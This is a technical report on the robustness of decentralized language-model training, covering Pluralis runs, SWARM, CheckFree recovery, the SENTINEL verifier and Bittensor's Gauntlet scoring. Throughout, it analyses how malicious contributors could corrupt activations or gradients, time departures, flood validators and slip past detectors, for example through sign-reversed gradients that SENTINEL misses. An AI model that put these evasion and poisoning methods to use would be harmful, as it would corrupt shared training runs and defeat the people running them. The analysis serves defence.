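A worker that joined Node-0 during training had to download 2.4 gigabytes of weights and other training data for each layer from a worker already in that stage. At 80 megabits per second, the download takes four minutes, and it uses all of the sender's bandwidth if the sender has the slower connection. Workers therefore sent this data only during the first 10% of a round and never during averaging. A newcomer that was more than five rounds behind when it started had to download everything again.

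These limits protect the averaging, but an attacker could keep requesting downloads without contributing. Ten completed downloads from a worker with an 80-megabit upload connection would occupy that connection for 40 minutes.

Pluralis also found that the DHT, which workers in all stages shared to report their progress and find each other, became a bottleneck as the run grew. It gave each stage its own DHT, so traffic in one stage no longer slowed the others. This handles ordinary growth well, but its benefit against an attacker is less certain, because overloading a single stage's DHT could be enough to stop the whole model.

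#### New workers at the front of the queue

SWARM gives new workers work first so that trainers can quickly measure their speed. In the published pseudocode, a newcomer starts with a total processing time close to zero. If the existing workers have totals of 600 seconds and take one second per microbatch, a newcomer that takes five seconds stays first in line for at least 120 microbatches. If the trainer sends these one at a time, they take ten minutes instead of two.

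In Node-0, slow machines joined and left often, and each one received work ahead of faster machines, which significantly reduced the whole system's throughput. Pluralis fixed this by placing newcomers at the back of the queue, so fast workers kept their priority.

An attacker could have exploited the original rule by repeatedly adding slow workers under new names, even if none of them sent false data or missed a deadline. The new rule removes this advantage, but it also makes fast, honest newcomers wait longer before trainers learn how useful they are.

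### Pluralis's later runs

A July 2026 opinion article in Fair Observer, *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, reported that Pluralis had trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June on thousands of graphics processors. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three runs: Node0-7.5B in September 2025, Pluralis-8B in May 2026 and Pluralis-13B in September 2026. The article's description fits Pluralis-8B, which lasted 40 days and could have continued into June, except that Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor nodes, not thousands.

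Pluralis-8B's main change was to stop requiring workers to average gradients at every step. Each worker updated its weights with its own gradients, and workers in the same stage occasionally averaged a small share of their weights in the background. If a worker missed an exchange, its weights could still drift from the others', but the other workers didn't have to wait for it.

Pluralis also changed how workers joined, using a service called the Authorizer to send them to the stages that most needed them and limit how quickly they could enter. This reduced the number of workers with outdated weights and made averaging more reliable. During the run, workers joined 669 times and left 607 times, about one change every 45 minutes, and the system still processed around 170,000 tokens per second.

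The rule for removing unreliable workers also became stricter. Node-0 let a worker miss half of all exchanges indefinitely, while Agora's limit of two failures in any three consecutive exchanges lets a worker miss only one in three. If the 85% participation threshold from Agora's tests also applied to deliberate failures, attackers who missed as many exchanges as allowed would have to make up 30% of the workers to lower participation to that threshold under Node-0's rule, and 45% under Agora's. They could do more damage in individual rounds by going silent at the same time. Because each Agora worker shuts itself down when it reaches the limit, an attacker with modified software could ignore the rule unless another part of the system enforced it.

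The churn figures are strong evidence that the system handles ordinary departures, but they don't show that it could survive losing most of its computing power. At one point during the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis's public dashboard showed the company operating 92% of the computing power and outside contributors operating 8%. If all the outside contributors had left then, the run would still have had most of its computing power.

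Pluralis-13B tested two further changes. Workers passed microbatches directly to each other instead of sending activations through central trainers, and they found each other through a new central directory, the Metadata Store. According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, peers sign their entries in the directory, which runs on the company's own machines. Finding peers therefore depends on Pluralis rather than on contributors staying online.

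### Rebuilding a lost stage

If a stage loses all its workers, training usually goes back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. This is awkward when stages progress independently. Node-0 saved each stage at about the same clock time instead of at the same step number, although Snewin says the run never had to return to a checkpoint.

Checkpoints use storage and bandwidth, and going back to one loses all the work since it was saved. A system called Bamboo avoids this by having each worker also store the next stage and compute its outputs, so that it can take over immediately if the next worker fails. The extra computation slows down every step, even when no worker fails.

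Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, proposed CheckFree, which needs neither checkpoints nor redundant computation. It replaces a lost stage with a weighted average of the stages before and after it:

W_lost = (a × W_before + b × W_after) / (a + b)

Here a and b are the squared sizes of the two neighbours' latest gradients, so the neighbour that is still changing more has more influence. If the neighbours' corresponding weights are 2.0 and 3.0, with a = 1 and b = 3, the replacement weight is 2.75. The new stage then trains with a step size 10% larger than before, to help it move away from this rough starting point.

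Neighbouring layers in a language model are partly interchangeable, and the model still functions when some layers are missing. This is why the average works as well as it does, even though it doesn't reproduce the lost weights.

The first and last stages have only one neighbour each, and replacing either with a copy of its neighbour works badly. A second version, CheckFree+, therefore swaps the order of the first two stages and of the last two for half of the microbatches during training. Each outer stage's neighbour learns to do a similar job, so a copy of it can serve as a replacement. The layers that convert words into numbers and back are small enough for neighbouring stages to store exact copies.

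Blagoev and colleagues tested the methods on models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. They simulated failures in which an entire stage disappeared with a probability of 5%, 10% or 16% per hour. For the 500-million-weight model, which had six stages, they calculated how many hours training would take to reach the same level of error:

| Method | 5% failures | 10% failures | 16% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
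| Checkpoints | 558 | 622 | 634 |
| Redundant computation | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| CheckFree | 368 | 406 | 563 |
| CheckFree+ | 355 | 368 | 461 |

CheckFree+ took 15% less time than redundant computation at the lowest failure rate but 10% more at the highest. Redundant computation lengthened a training step from 91 to 151 seconds, but each replacement in CheckFree+ sets the model back a little, so when failures are frequent enough, redundant computation takes less time overall.

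The repairs also left a small loss in quality. After 30,000 steps at the highest failure rate, the 1.5-billion-weight model trained with CheckFree+ had a perplexity of 17.07 on web text, compared with 16.07 without failures. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The gap was smaller on books, 13.46 compared with 13.32.

These results assume that a replacement machine is available almost immediately, but finding a suitable one in a volunteer run may take much longer. Recovery itself took about 30 seconds. The simulations ran on a single server with eight processors, using network delays measured between five cloud locations, so they don't show how the method would handle the membership problems Pluralis encountered.

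CheckFree also fails if two neighbouring stages disappear together, because each lost stage then has no intact neighbour on one side. Redundant computation has the same weakness. Of the methods Blagoev and colleagues compare, only checkpointing can recover from such a loss, and it was the slowest in the tests.

### Random departures and timed ones

Systems that survive random departures do so partly because the losses are usually spread across stages. In the earlier example of four stages with ten workers each, if ten of the 40 workers leave at random, the chance that they leave a stage empty is about 1 in 212 million. Even if 20 leave, the chance is only about 1 in 1,150. But an attacker who can target the workers in one stage can empty it by disabling just ten.

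Accidental losses can also be concentrated in one stage. Blagoev and colleagues point out that the machines in a stage would often be in the same region, to speed up their communication. If demand there rises, a cloud provider may withdraw them all at once. Spreading a stage over several providers reduces this risk but slows averaging. It also does not protect against an attacker who controls machines in several places.

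Attackers who join a run and then leave can do harm even though they remove only the computing power they brought, because the run may have changed in the meantime. Suppose 12 attackers join one stage of the 40-worker run. SWARM then rebalances the 52 workers towards 13 per stage. In the worst case, all the workers that move away are honest, which leaves 12 attackers and one honest worker in the stage.

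If the attackers then leave together, the run drops to a tenth of its original speed. SWARM moves one worker at a time, so at one move every five minutes, restoring the stage to ten workers takes 45 minutes. If the last honest worker also fails during that time, the stage's weights are lost. SWARM's simulation could not reveal this problem because it removed workers from random stages.

Automatic placement of newcomers has a similar weakness. A stage full of attackers appears to have enough workers, so the Authorizer would send honest newcomers to other stages. The Authorizer limits how fast workers can join, which slows such an attack. Keeping several trusted workers in every stage, and not counting untrusted workers as replacements for them, would protect the run better, but the run would then depend on whoever supplied the trusted machines.

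An attacker can also do more damage than random failures by choosing when or where to strike. In the tests of the 500-million-weight model, checkpoints were 100 steps apart, or about two and a half hours. A random failure loses half of that on average, while one timed just before the next save loses nearly all of it. Someone who could remove all of a stage's workers before every save would stop the run from making lasting progress. With CheckFree, the attacker would target neighbouring stages together. If two of six stages fail at random, they are neighbours one time in three.

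Timing matters less when workers don't all have to be ready at the same moment, as with the background averaging in Pluralis-8B. Pluralis has since described a way to loosen the long-interval synchronization that INTELLECT-1 used. Workers mix their weights with those of some peers instead of calculating one exact average, and they do part of this exchange while they continue training. In tests on models with about a billion weights, the method performed about as well as the original and handled failures better.

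Neither method helps if a stage has no workers left. Pluralis' *Overview* of Agora predicts that a long run will eventually attract peers who join in order to disrupt it. To test whether training can withstand such peers, researchers would have to let them choose their stage and leave together at the worst moment, instead of removing machines at random.

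## Corrupted messages between parts of a split model, 2023–2026

A worker in a pipeline can also ruin a run by sending false data on time. Robust averaging rules such as Krum compare workers' gradients just before combining them. This check comes too late in a pipeline, because the next stage starts computing with a false activation as soon as it arrives.

### How one false activation spreads

Consider a model with three stages, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight. The weights are 2, 3 and 0.5, the input is 1 and the correct answer is 4. Training tries to reduce (output − 4)²/2. Suppose the second stage reverses the sign of its output:

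| | Honest run | Second stage reverses its output |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 sends | 2 | 2 |
| Stage 2 sends | 6 | −6 |
| Stage 3 outputs | 3 | −3 |
| Gradient for stage 3's weight | −6 | 42 |
| Gradient for stage 1's weight | −1.5 | −10.5 |

Stages 1 and 3 do all their calculations correctly in both cases. With a step size of 0.01, stage 3's weight should rise from 0.5 to 0.56, but the attack makes it fall to 0.08. Stage 1's weight moves in the right direction but seven times as far as it should.

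If each stage has several workers, they still average their gradients, and Krum might reject the 42. But it would then reject an honest worker's gradient in stage 3 and leave the attacker in stage 2. Krum also needs most gradients to be sound, which may not be the case in a pipeline even if most workers are honest. Suppose a quarter of the workers in each of 13 stages send false values. A batch that takes a random route has only a 2.4% chance (0.75¹³) of avoiding them all, so nearly all the gradients in the last of these stages come from corrupted input.

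Comparing workers' activations to detect corruption is hard because workers in the same stage process different data. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, note that activations vary more with the data than gradients do. They add that most organizers can afford only one pipeline, which leaves each stage without a second worker for comparison.

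### Reversed activations and random gradients

Lu and colleagues tested how much damage such messages do when a pipeline fine-tunes (further trains) a language model. They divided the models among six kinds of graphics processor. In a fixed share of the training steps, an attacker controlled one stage other than the first or last. In a forward attack, that stage reversed the signs of its activations. In a backward attack, it replaced the gradients it should have passed back with random numbers.

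The table gives the perplexity of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights. The percentages are the share of steps under attack.

| Training text | No attack | Forward, 30% | Forward, 70% | Backward, 30% | Backward, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 40 | 56 | 2,504 | 25 | 788 |
| Abstracts of papers | 35 | 29 | 843 | 23 | 275 |
| Web pages | 53 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

Attacks in 70% of steps left the model useless. But at 30%, the attacked model did better than the unattacked one in three of the six tests. Lu and colleagues suggest that the unattacked models had memorized their training text. They had switched off dropout, a standard way to reduce memorization by randomly disabling parts of a model, because their defence needs repeated calculations to give the same result. With such a weak baseline, the 30% results are little evidence of the attack's effect, but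 memorization can't explain a rise from 40 to 2,504.

### Repeating the previous stage's work

Lu and colleagues propose a defence in which every stage also holds a copy of the previous stage's layers and uses it to check that stage's output. In the example above, stage 2 would have to send stage 3 both its input, 2, and its output, 6. Stage 3 would multiply 2 by its copy of stage 2's weight, 3, and confirm the 6. If stage 2 sent −6 as its output instead, the check would fail.

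A more careful attacker could send −2 and −6, which match. Stage 1 therefore also sends its output directly to stage 3, so that stage 3 can detect that stage 2's input was 2. Lu and colleagues call this direct link a jumping connection.

A failed check doesn't identify the attacker, because the stage that reports it may be raising a false alarm. The design adds a trusted central server that relays the messages, which narrows the suspects to two neighbouring stages. The server bypasses both for that step and passes the data from the stage before them to the stage after them. Training continues, but a six-stage model runs that step without a third of its stages. An attacker could use this rule to have an honest neighbour bypassed by raising false alarms.

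*Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), the version of the work presented at the machine learning conference ICML, claims that the checks detect an attacker within the same step with 100% probability. This is plausible for an attacker who controls one stage. But each stage's calculation has only one checker, so if two neighbouring stages collude, the second can accept whatever the first sends.

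In the 2023 tests, with forward attacks in half of the steps, the defence lowered the perplexity of a 7-billion-weight Bloom model on web pages from 3,077 to 53. Without any attack, the model had a perplexity of 103. The defended models did better than the unattacked ones in all eight comparisons, probably because skipping stages also discourages memorization. The tests therefore show that the defence prevents a collapse, but not how much it reduces quality.

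Checking every stage this way halves throughput, because each worker computes the layers of two stages instead of one. Each worker also needs enough memory for two stages, which is a problem in a system meant for computers that can hold only a small part of the model. Lu and colleagues describe achieving robustness, efficiency and accuracy together as close to an "impossible trinity".

### Comparing messages with a running average

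SENTINEL, the Pluralis system, is designed to detect false messages without repeating any worker's calculation. Trusted computers called verifiers inspect every activation and gradient passing between stages. In a run based on SWARM, the trainers already relay these messages, so they can also check them. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that renting a trainer costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker.

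The SENTINEL paper also compares the method's throughput of 12,966 tokens per second with 6,483 for a system that duplicates all work. The second figure is a conceptual estimate that halves SENTINEL's throughput, on the assumption that half of the workers would repeat the other half's work.

A verifier keeps a running average m of the messages from each stage:

m_new = β × m_old + (1 − β) × (average of the stage's latest messages)

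In the main experiments, β was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. If one number in the running activation average is 2.0 and the latest messages average 2.5, the new value is 2.05. The average therefore follows slow changes during training but reacts little to a sudden one. The verifier compares each message with the average from before that step and leaves suspicious messages out of the next update.

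In a test where attackers sent old activations, comparing messages only with the stage's current average made 77% of accusations wrong and let the model's loss rise to 6.25. With the running average, which includes earlier steps, the loss was 3.83.

The verifier measures the distance between a message and the running average in four ways:

- The mean absolute difference averages the gaps between corresponding numbers.
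- The normalized Euclidean distance first rescales both sets of numbers to the same mean and spread, then averages the squared gaps.
- The sign flip ratio is the share of numbers whose sign differs.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets onto random directions and compares how the projected values are distributed.

One measure can miss what another detects. Suppose the running average is (2, −1, 1, −2):

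| Message | Mean absolute difference | Normalized distance | Signs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (2.2, −0.8, 0.9, −2.3) | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Doubled: (4, −2, 2, −4) | 1.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Reversed: (−2, 1, −1, 2) | 3 | 4 | 100% |

The normalized distance and the sign flip ratio do not detect the doubled message at all. SENTINEL flags a message if any of the four measures is outside its normal range. When Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the measures against a mixture of attacks, the final loss was 3.83 with all four together. With only one measure, it ranged from 3.88 for the mean absolute difference to 10.27 for the normalized distance.

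### Setting the alarm threshold

Normal distances change as the model learns, so each verifier derives its thresholds from messages it has recently accepted, over a window of 100 steps in the experiments. It finds the median distance, q₂, and the quartiles q₁ and q₃, between which the middle half of the distances lie. It flags a message with distance Γ if

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k × (q₃ − q₁)

Suppose the quartiles are 0.18 and 0.24, the median is 0.20 and k is 1.5. The margin is 1.5 × 0.06 = 0.09, so the verifier accepts distances between 0.11 and 0.29. A distance of zero falls outside this range, so a worker can't pass by copying the running average.

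If too many recently accepted messages would fall outside the range, the verifier raises k, for example by 10%, and checks again. If too few would, it lowers k. The target share of accepted messages outside the range was between 0.01% and 5%, depending on the model and the kind of message. The thresholds adapt automatically during training, but the settings that control how they adapt have to be tuned. Dolatabadi and colleagues chose these settings in trial runs for each configuration.

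Tightening the threshold blocks more harmful messages but also catches more honest workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that training approaches a region around a stationary point, where the true gradient is zero, if fewer than half the workers in each stage are malicious and the threshold is fixed at τ. The region's size is proportional to τ. The proof also assumes that each stage can enlarge a disturbance only by a limited factor, but these factors multiply across stages. If every stage can enlarge a disturbance by 20%, it can grow almost elevenfold over 13 stages.

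### Taint marks and bans

This growth can also cause verifiers to flag the wrong worker. A small corruption may pass the check after stage 4 but trigger an alarm after stage 9, where the flagged worker is honest but received bad input. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect.

When a verifier catches a false activation, it tells the verifiers of later stages, which mark the batch as tainted and don't count its deviations against their workers. The batch continues to the end of the pipeline. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace its gradients with the stored running averages, so workers still have something to process and the attacker gets no sign of detection. When a verifier catches a false gradient, it alerts the verifiers of earlier stages instead, because those are the stages the gradient would damage.

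The verifier adds one violation to a worker's count for each flagged message and bans the worker permanently at five violations. It bans a worker immediately if the distance is 100 times the threshold. After 100 clean steps in a row, it removes one violation, so an honest worker can recover from an occasional false alarm.

An attacker that sends one false message every 101 steps can therefore stay in the run indefinitely. The damage is small if the verifier catches each message. In a run with eight parallel pipelines, 26 such attackers would spoil about 3% of the batches.

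Under another rule, if more than half the workers in a stage trigger alarms in the same step, the verifier treats this as a natural change in the data or the model, removes the taint marks and lets the values into the running average. In a stage of eight, three attackers acting together would benefit from this rule if just two honest workers triggered false alarms in the same step.

### Results with a quarter of the workers malicious

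The main experiment trained a language model with 0.6 billion weights, split into 16 stages with eight workers each, 128 in total. Dolatabadi and colleagues simulated the workers on servers with eight graphics processors each. All workers in the first stage and the last two stages were honest. In each of the other stages, two of the eight workers were malicious. The malicious workers began attacking six at a time. Verification started after 1,000 steps without attacks, and the run ended after 5,000.

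Without an attack, the loss on text kept out of training was about 3.82, as if the model were choosing evenly among 46 tokens. When attackers sent all-zero activations and nobody checked them, the loss rose to 11.76, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 128,000 tokens. With SENTINEL, the loss under the same attack was 3.81.

| False data | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | Attackers caught |
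|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, all zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations, random values | 7.78 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Activations, 100 steps old | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Activations, signs reversed | 4.11 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients, 100 steps old | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients, subtle noise | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
| Gradients, all signs reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Gradients, 1% of signs reversed | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

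When workers sent false activations, SENTINEL usually banned them within six or seven steps, soon after their fifth violation. Some attacks do serious damage within a few steps, so Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random spot checks like those in the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues. Subtle noise in the gradients took much longer to detect, about 210 steps on average in the reported case.

SENTINEL also caught every malicious worker when the attackers knew its method. These workers kept their own running averages and sent values that drifted slowly away from those averages. Without verification, this attack raised the loss to about 7.78, whether it targeted activations or gradients.

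SENTINEL failed most clearly on sign changes in gradients. It missed every worker that reversed all or some of its gradient signs, and reversing a random 1% of signs did more harm than reversing all of them. SENTINEL probably missed these workers because gradients fluctuate around zero, so even an honest worker's gradient signs often differ from those of the running average.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection have little effect. The model did keep learning, but its quality was noticeably worse, since a loss of 3.99 is like choosing among 54 tokens instead of 46. It is unclear from the main experiment whether the gap would grow in a longer run. In 30,000-step tests with a mixture of attacks, the loss stayed within 0.1 of the unattacked model's. Half of the workers in those tests were malicious, but only one attacked at a time.

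### Honest workers banned by mistake

Detection becomes less precise when there are more attackers and they use different methods. In one test on the same 0.6-billion-weight model, three of the eight workers in each exposed stage were malicious. The published percentages work out to 36 of 39 attackers caught and seven of the 65 honest workers in those stages wrongly accused. On two other text datasets, there were eight and three wrongful accusations.

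If SENTINEL bans every worker it accuses, the exposed stages in the first of these runs keep 61 of their 104 workers. They would run at 59% of their original speed if the bans were spread evenly. A stage that lost all three of its attackers and two honest workers would drop to 38% and slow the whole pipeline. Dolatabadi and colleagues reply that a real run has plenty of workers in each stage, so removing some need not reduce throughput. Their tables report the model's loss after a fixed number of steps, not the time those steps took.

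The worst result came from a model with 1.2 billion weights, trained by 64 workers in eight stages. When attackers sent activations that were 100 steps old, SENTINEL caught every attacker, but only 37.5% of its accusations were correct. Attackers also made up 37.5% of the workers in the exposed stages, so accusing every worker in those stages would have worked just as well. The final loss was 3.77, compared with 3.72 without an attack, so someone watching only the loss might have missed the problem.

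On the same model, SENTINEL caught none of the workers that added random noise to their activations or gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that they did little tuning for the larger model and that false alarms need to be reduced. An organizer who scales up a run can't just reuse the settings from a smaller one.

SWARM's changing routes make false bans more dangerous. With fixed routes, an undetected attacker corrupts one pipeline, and at worst the verifiers wrongly accuse that pipeline's workers. In SWARM, batches from every trainer eventually pass through the attacker, so the attacker's false values can enter every trainer's running average. The trainers may then accuse all the honest workers in a stage.

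An attacker could try to stop the run by sending false data that leads the trainers to remove the workers the run needs, even if the data doesn't ruin the model. The experiments counted false accusations as detector errors, but none of the attacks was designed to cause them.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL in a SWARM run on 128 separate cloud machines, with 32 trainers and 37.5% of the workers in the exposed stages malicious. Every worker it flagged was malicious. It caught 75% of the attackers when they corrupted only gradients and 67% when some also corrupted activations, and the model continued to learn. The results are encouraging, but the run lasted only 2,500 steps.

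The trainers in that design share their violation counts through the distributed hash table, so an attacker can't start with a clean record at each trainer. The published pseudocode stores the counts as ordinary entries and shows no signatures. A real system would have to prevent workers from writing to these entries, because anyone who could raise an honest worker's count could get that worker banned without corrupting any messages.

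### How many attackers random placement can absorb

SENTINEL needs fewer than half the workers in every stage to be malicious, and a run that is mostly honest overall may still contain a bad stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a lemma for p stages of d workers each, with workers assigned to stages at random. The chance that any stage loses its honest majority is at most ε if the number of attackers, b, satisfies

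b ≤ d × p/2 − p × √((d/2) × ln(p/ε))

The first term is half of all workers, and the second is a safety margin for uneven placement. With 16 stages and a 5% chance of failure, ln(16/0.05) is about 5.77:

| | 8 workers per stage | 100 workers per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Total workers | 128 | 1,600 |
| Half of all workers | 64 | 800 |
| Safety margin | 76.9 | 271.7 |
| Attackers allowed | No guarantee | 528 |

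The lemma gives no guarantee for the 128-worker layout used in the experiments. It doesn't cover even a single attacker until each stage has 12 workers. With 100 workers per stage, the guarantee holds even if attackers make up about a third of the run, but stages that large are rare in practice. Pluralis's own Node-0 run often had far fewer than 50 workers in a stage.

The lemma is conservative, and calculating the probabilities directly gives a somewhat better answer. Twelve attackers placed at random among 128 workers would make up at least half of some stage about 4% of the time. With 32 attackers, a quarter of the total, this would happen about 84% of the time. The main experiment avoided the problem by putting exactly two attackers in each exposed stage.

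Random placement is also an assumption, and it does not hold for Agora, which places new workers where they are most needed. An attacker could therefore wait until a particular stage was short of workers and then join with several machines at once.

### The honest workers SENTINEL assumes

The running averages and thresholds must start from uncorrupted data, so SENTINEL begins with a period in which every worker is honest. This period lasted for 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main experiments. When the checks started earlier, SENTINEL still caught the attackers but also flagged many honest workers, because messages change quickly at the beginning of training.

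Dolatabadi and colleagues answer that organizers commonly start a run on their own machines anyway. In their example, the owner of a 40-layer model begins with 40 machines and later admits 280 volunteers, and then controls 12.5% of the 320 workers.

The experiments relied on more trust than this example suggests, because every worker in the first layer and the last two was honest. An attacker in the first layer could corrupt the data before any check, and one in the last two could falsify the error from which all gradients are computed. In the 40-layer model, with eight workers per layer, keeping those three layers honest would require 24 trusted machines. Adding the owner's original machine in each of the other 37 layers brings the total to 61 of 320, or 19%. In the 1.2-billion-weight experiment, attackers were excluded from three of the eight stages.

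The main experiments also limit how many attackers act together. In a separate test with three malicious workers out of eight in each exposed stage, SENTINEL remained effective when up to 60% of the attackers coordinated, but false accusations increased sharply above that level. Someone who controls many identities has no reason to coordinate only 60% of them, and could also coordinate them in ways the test didn't cover, such as choosing which honest workers to implicate.

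### Silence and floods remain untested

Every attack in the SENTINEL experiments delivers a message of the right size at the expected time, including the "delay attack", which sends old values on time. Dolatabadi and colleagues include both withheld updates and floods in their definition of denial of service, but the experiments have no worker that withholds a message, answers just before a deadline or overwhelms a verifier with requests. Lu and colleagues also test only changes to what a stage sends.

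A running average can't flag a message that doesn't arrive, so a run still needs the timeouts and alternative routes that SWARM provides. SENTINEL permanently removes a worker that sends five detectably false messages in quick succession, whereas SWARM's ban on a silent worker usually ends within minutes.

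## Junk updates in networks that pay contributors, 2024–2026

Some training networks pay people for their updates, which gives them a reason to send junk even if they want the run to continue. Bittensor, a blockchain network, pays in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. It consists of many marketplaces, called subnets, each with its own task. Contributors do the task, validators score their work, and higher scores earn more TAO. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes the network as the largest decentralized AI project by market capitalization, at about $2.12 billion.

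### Why junk can pay

Suppose an honest contributor spends $8 a day on computing and earns $10. Someone else registers under 630 names and sends random numbers from each, which costs 2 cents a day per name. If one name in 100 escapes detection each day and earns $10, each name brings in 10 cents a day on average, a profit of 8 cents. The total profit is about $50 a day, compared with the honest contributor's $2. The 630 junk updates also take up as much of the validators' time as the same number from a saboteur would.

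Copying also takes little computation. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways to cheat when peers can read each other's updates. A peer can copy another peer's update and submit it before the round closes, or register several times and submit the same update under each name.

Paid competitions on Bittensor have already attracted such shortcuts. Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* describes a subnet that rewarded the best automated shopping assistant. Within weeks, programs that returned stored answers dominated the ranking, some with scores above 90%. TAO Daily's *From Exploits to Excellence* describes a model-training competition in which some participants trained on the test data and others copied the leaders. Neither competition was a shared training run, but the participants had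 the same motive as contributors who send junk updates.

Changing who gets paid can create other problems. In 2024, each contributor to Bittensor's Subnet 9 trained a complete model alone, and the contributor with the best model received the whole reward. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib et al., 2025) says this encouraged contributors to hoard their models.

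Operators can also pay contributors less. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that Templar, a subnet for shared model training, withheld 50% of contributors' rewards during its largest run. After the run it withheld 95%, or 100% if it detected cheating. Lower rewards make junk less profitable, but they reduce honest contributors' income and don't deter someone who wants the run to fail.

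### How Gauntlet scores an update

Templar decides whom to pay, and whose updates to use, with a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin and colleagues first used it to train Templar-1B, a language model with 1.2 billion weights. Each round works as follows:

1. Each peer trains on data assigned to it for that round and writes its update to its own cloud storage, which all the others can read.
2. The validator ignores updates that arrive outside a short window at the end of the round.
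3. It runs cheap checks on many of the updates.
4. It picks a few peers at random and tests how much their updates improve the model.
5. It adjusts those peers' ratings and calculates everyone's score.
6. The 15 peers with the highest scores supply the updates for the average, with equal weight.

The cheap checks confirm that an update exists, arrived on time and has the right dimensions and number format. Each peer also sends two weights from every part of its model, which the validator compares with its own copy:

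sync score = average difference between the weights / α

Here α is the step size. Templar-1B keeps only the sign of each number in the averaged update, so each weight moves up or down by exactly α per round. If α is 0.001 and the sampled weights differ by 0.004 on average, the sync score is 4, which suggests the peer has missed at least four rounds. Gauntlet allows a score of up to 3.

The full test takes more computation. The validator measures the model's loss on a small amount of data, applies the peer's update with a reduced step size and measures the loss again. It does this once with the peer's assigned data and once with random data. The numbers in this table are illustrative:

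| Update | Loss reduction on assigned data | Loss reduction on random data |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Copied from another peer | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Random values | −0.003 | −0.003 |

An honest update usually helps most on the data that the peer trained on. A copied update also improves the model, but it has no special advantage on the copier's assigned data. The validator records this difference in a running score, μ:

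μ_new = γ × μ_old + (1 − γ) × s

The value of s is 1 if the update helped more on the assigned data and −1 if it helped less. An honest peer's μ therefore rises over time, while a copier's stays close to zero. With γ = 0.9, ten good results in a row raise μ from 0 to 0.65. Each failure in the low-compute checks multiplies μ by 0.75, so three failures reduce it by more than half.

Loss reductions vary too much between rounds to compare peers tested at different times, so Gauntlet ranks each peer only against others tested in the same round. It feeds these rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A peer's score is its OpenSkill rating multiplied by μ.

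The network pays each peer in proportion to the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score. If four peers are 0, 1, 2 and 3 points above the lowest, they receive 0%, 7%, 29% and 64% of the reward. Lidin and colleagues chose the square to encourage someone with ten graphics processors to run one strong peer instead of ten weak ones. The incentive works only if the gap grows faster than the square root of computing power. If ten processors raise the gap only from 1 to 3, one strong peer earns less than ten weak ones (9 shares against 10).

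Gauntlet also scales all the selected updates to the same size before averaging them, so a peer can't dominate the result by sending enormous values. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious peer can still do harm if the scores don't expose it, or if it sends a bad value before its score has fallen.

Templar-1B trained for 20,000 rounds with open registration and performed about as well as a centrally trained comparison model. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. A separate simulation had three peers, none of which sent deliberate junk. A peer that processed twice as much data earned a higher rating, and another peer's rating dropped quickly after it fell three rounds behind.

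### When junk uses up the tests

A validator can fully test only a limited number of updates per round. In Templar-1B, the limit was five. Suppose a larger validator can test ten, and 70 honest peers submit one update each. If the validator chooses at random, each honest update has a 1 in 7 chance of being tested. If an attacker adds 630 junk updates, that chance falls to 1 in 70, and on average only one of the ten tests goes to an honest update.

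Lidin and colleagues report that a round in their later Covenant-72B run took about 21 minutes, 20 of them spent on computation. At that speed, the flood would increase the average time between an honest peer's tests from 2.5 hours to 25. The table shows how different remedies would change that interval.

| Situation | Chance of a test per round | Average time between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 70 honest updates, no junk | 1 in 7 | 2.5 hours |
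| 630 junk updates added | 1 in 70 | 25 hours |
| Cheap checks remove 90% of the junk | 1 in 13 | 4.7 hours |
| Fees deter 90% of the junk | 1 in 13 | 4.7 hours |
| 192 places in total, 122 of them junk | 1 in 19 | 6.8 hours |
| Eight of the ten tests reserved for the 70 rated peers | 1 in 9 for rated peers, 1 in 315 for the others | 3.1 hours for rated peers, 4.6 days for the others |

The flood would not stop a Gauntlet run immediately, because the highest-rated peers would keep supplying updates. But a peer that earned its rating honestly and then started sending harmful updates could go a day without a full test. New peers would also take longer to earn a rating, so the run would have fewer replacements when established peers left.

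Adding validators would increase the number of tests, but each validator needs enough hardware to run the model, while the attacker can add junk almost for free. Some Bittensor validators also copy other validators' published scores instead of doing their own tests.

Payment rewards volume, so it can strain validators even when the work is genuine. Templar Research's *grail-v0* reports that the top contributor to Templar's reinforcement learning system submits more than 7,000 results per window, while a single processor running the default software submits about 128.

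### What cheap checks miss

Checking the format of an update takes little computation, but the validator has to download the update first. Contributors to Covenant-72B sent 64 of every 4,096 numbers in an update, at 14 bits each. For a model with 72.7 billion weights, each update is about 2 gigabytes, so 630 junk updates would add about 1.25 terabytes per round. A validator could avoid most of these downloads by rejecting files of the wrong size, but the attacker could then send files of the right size.

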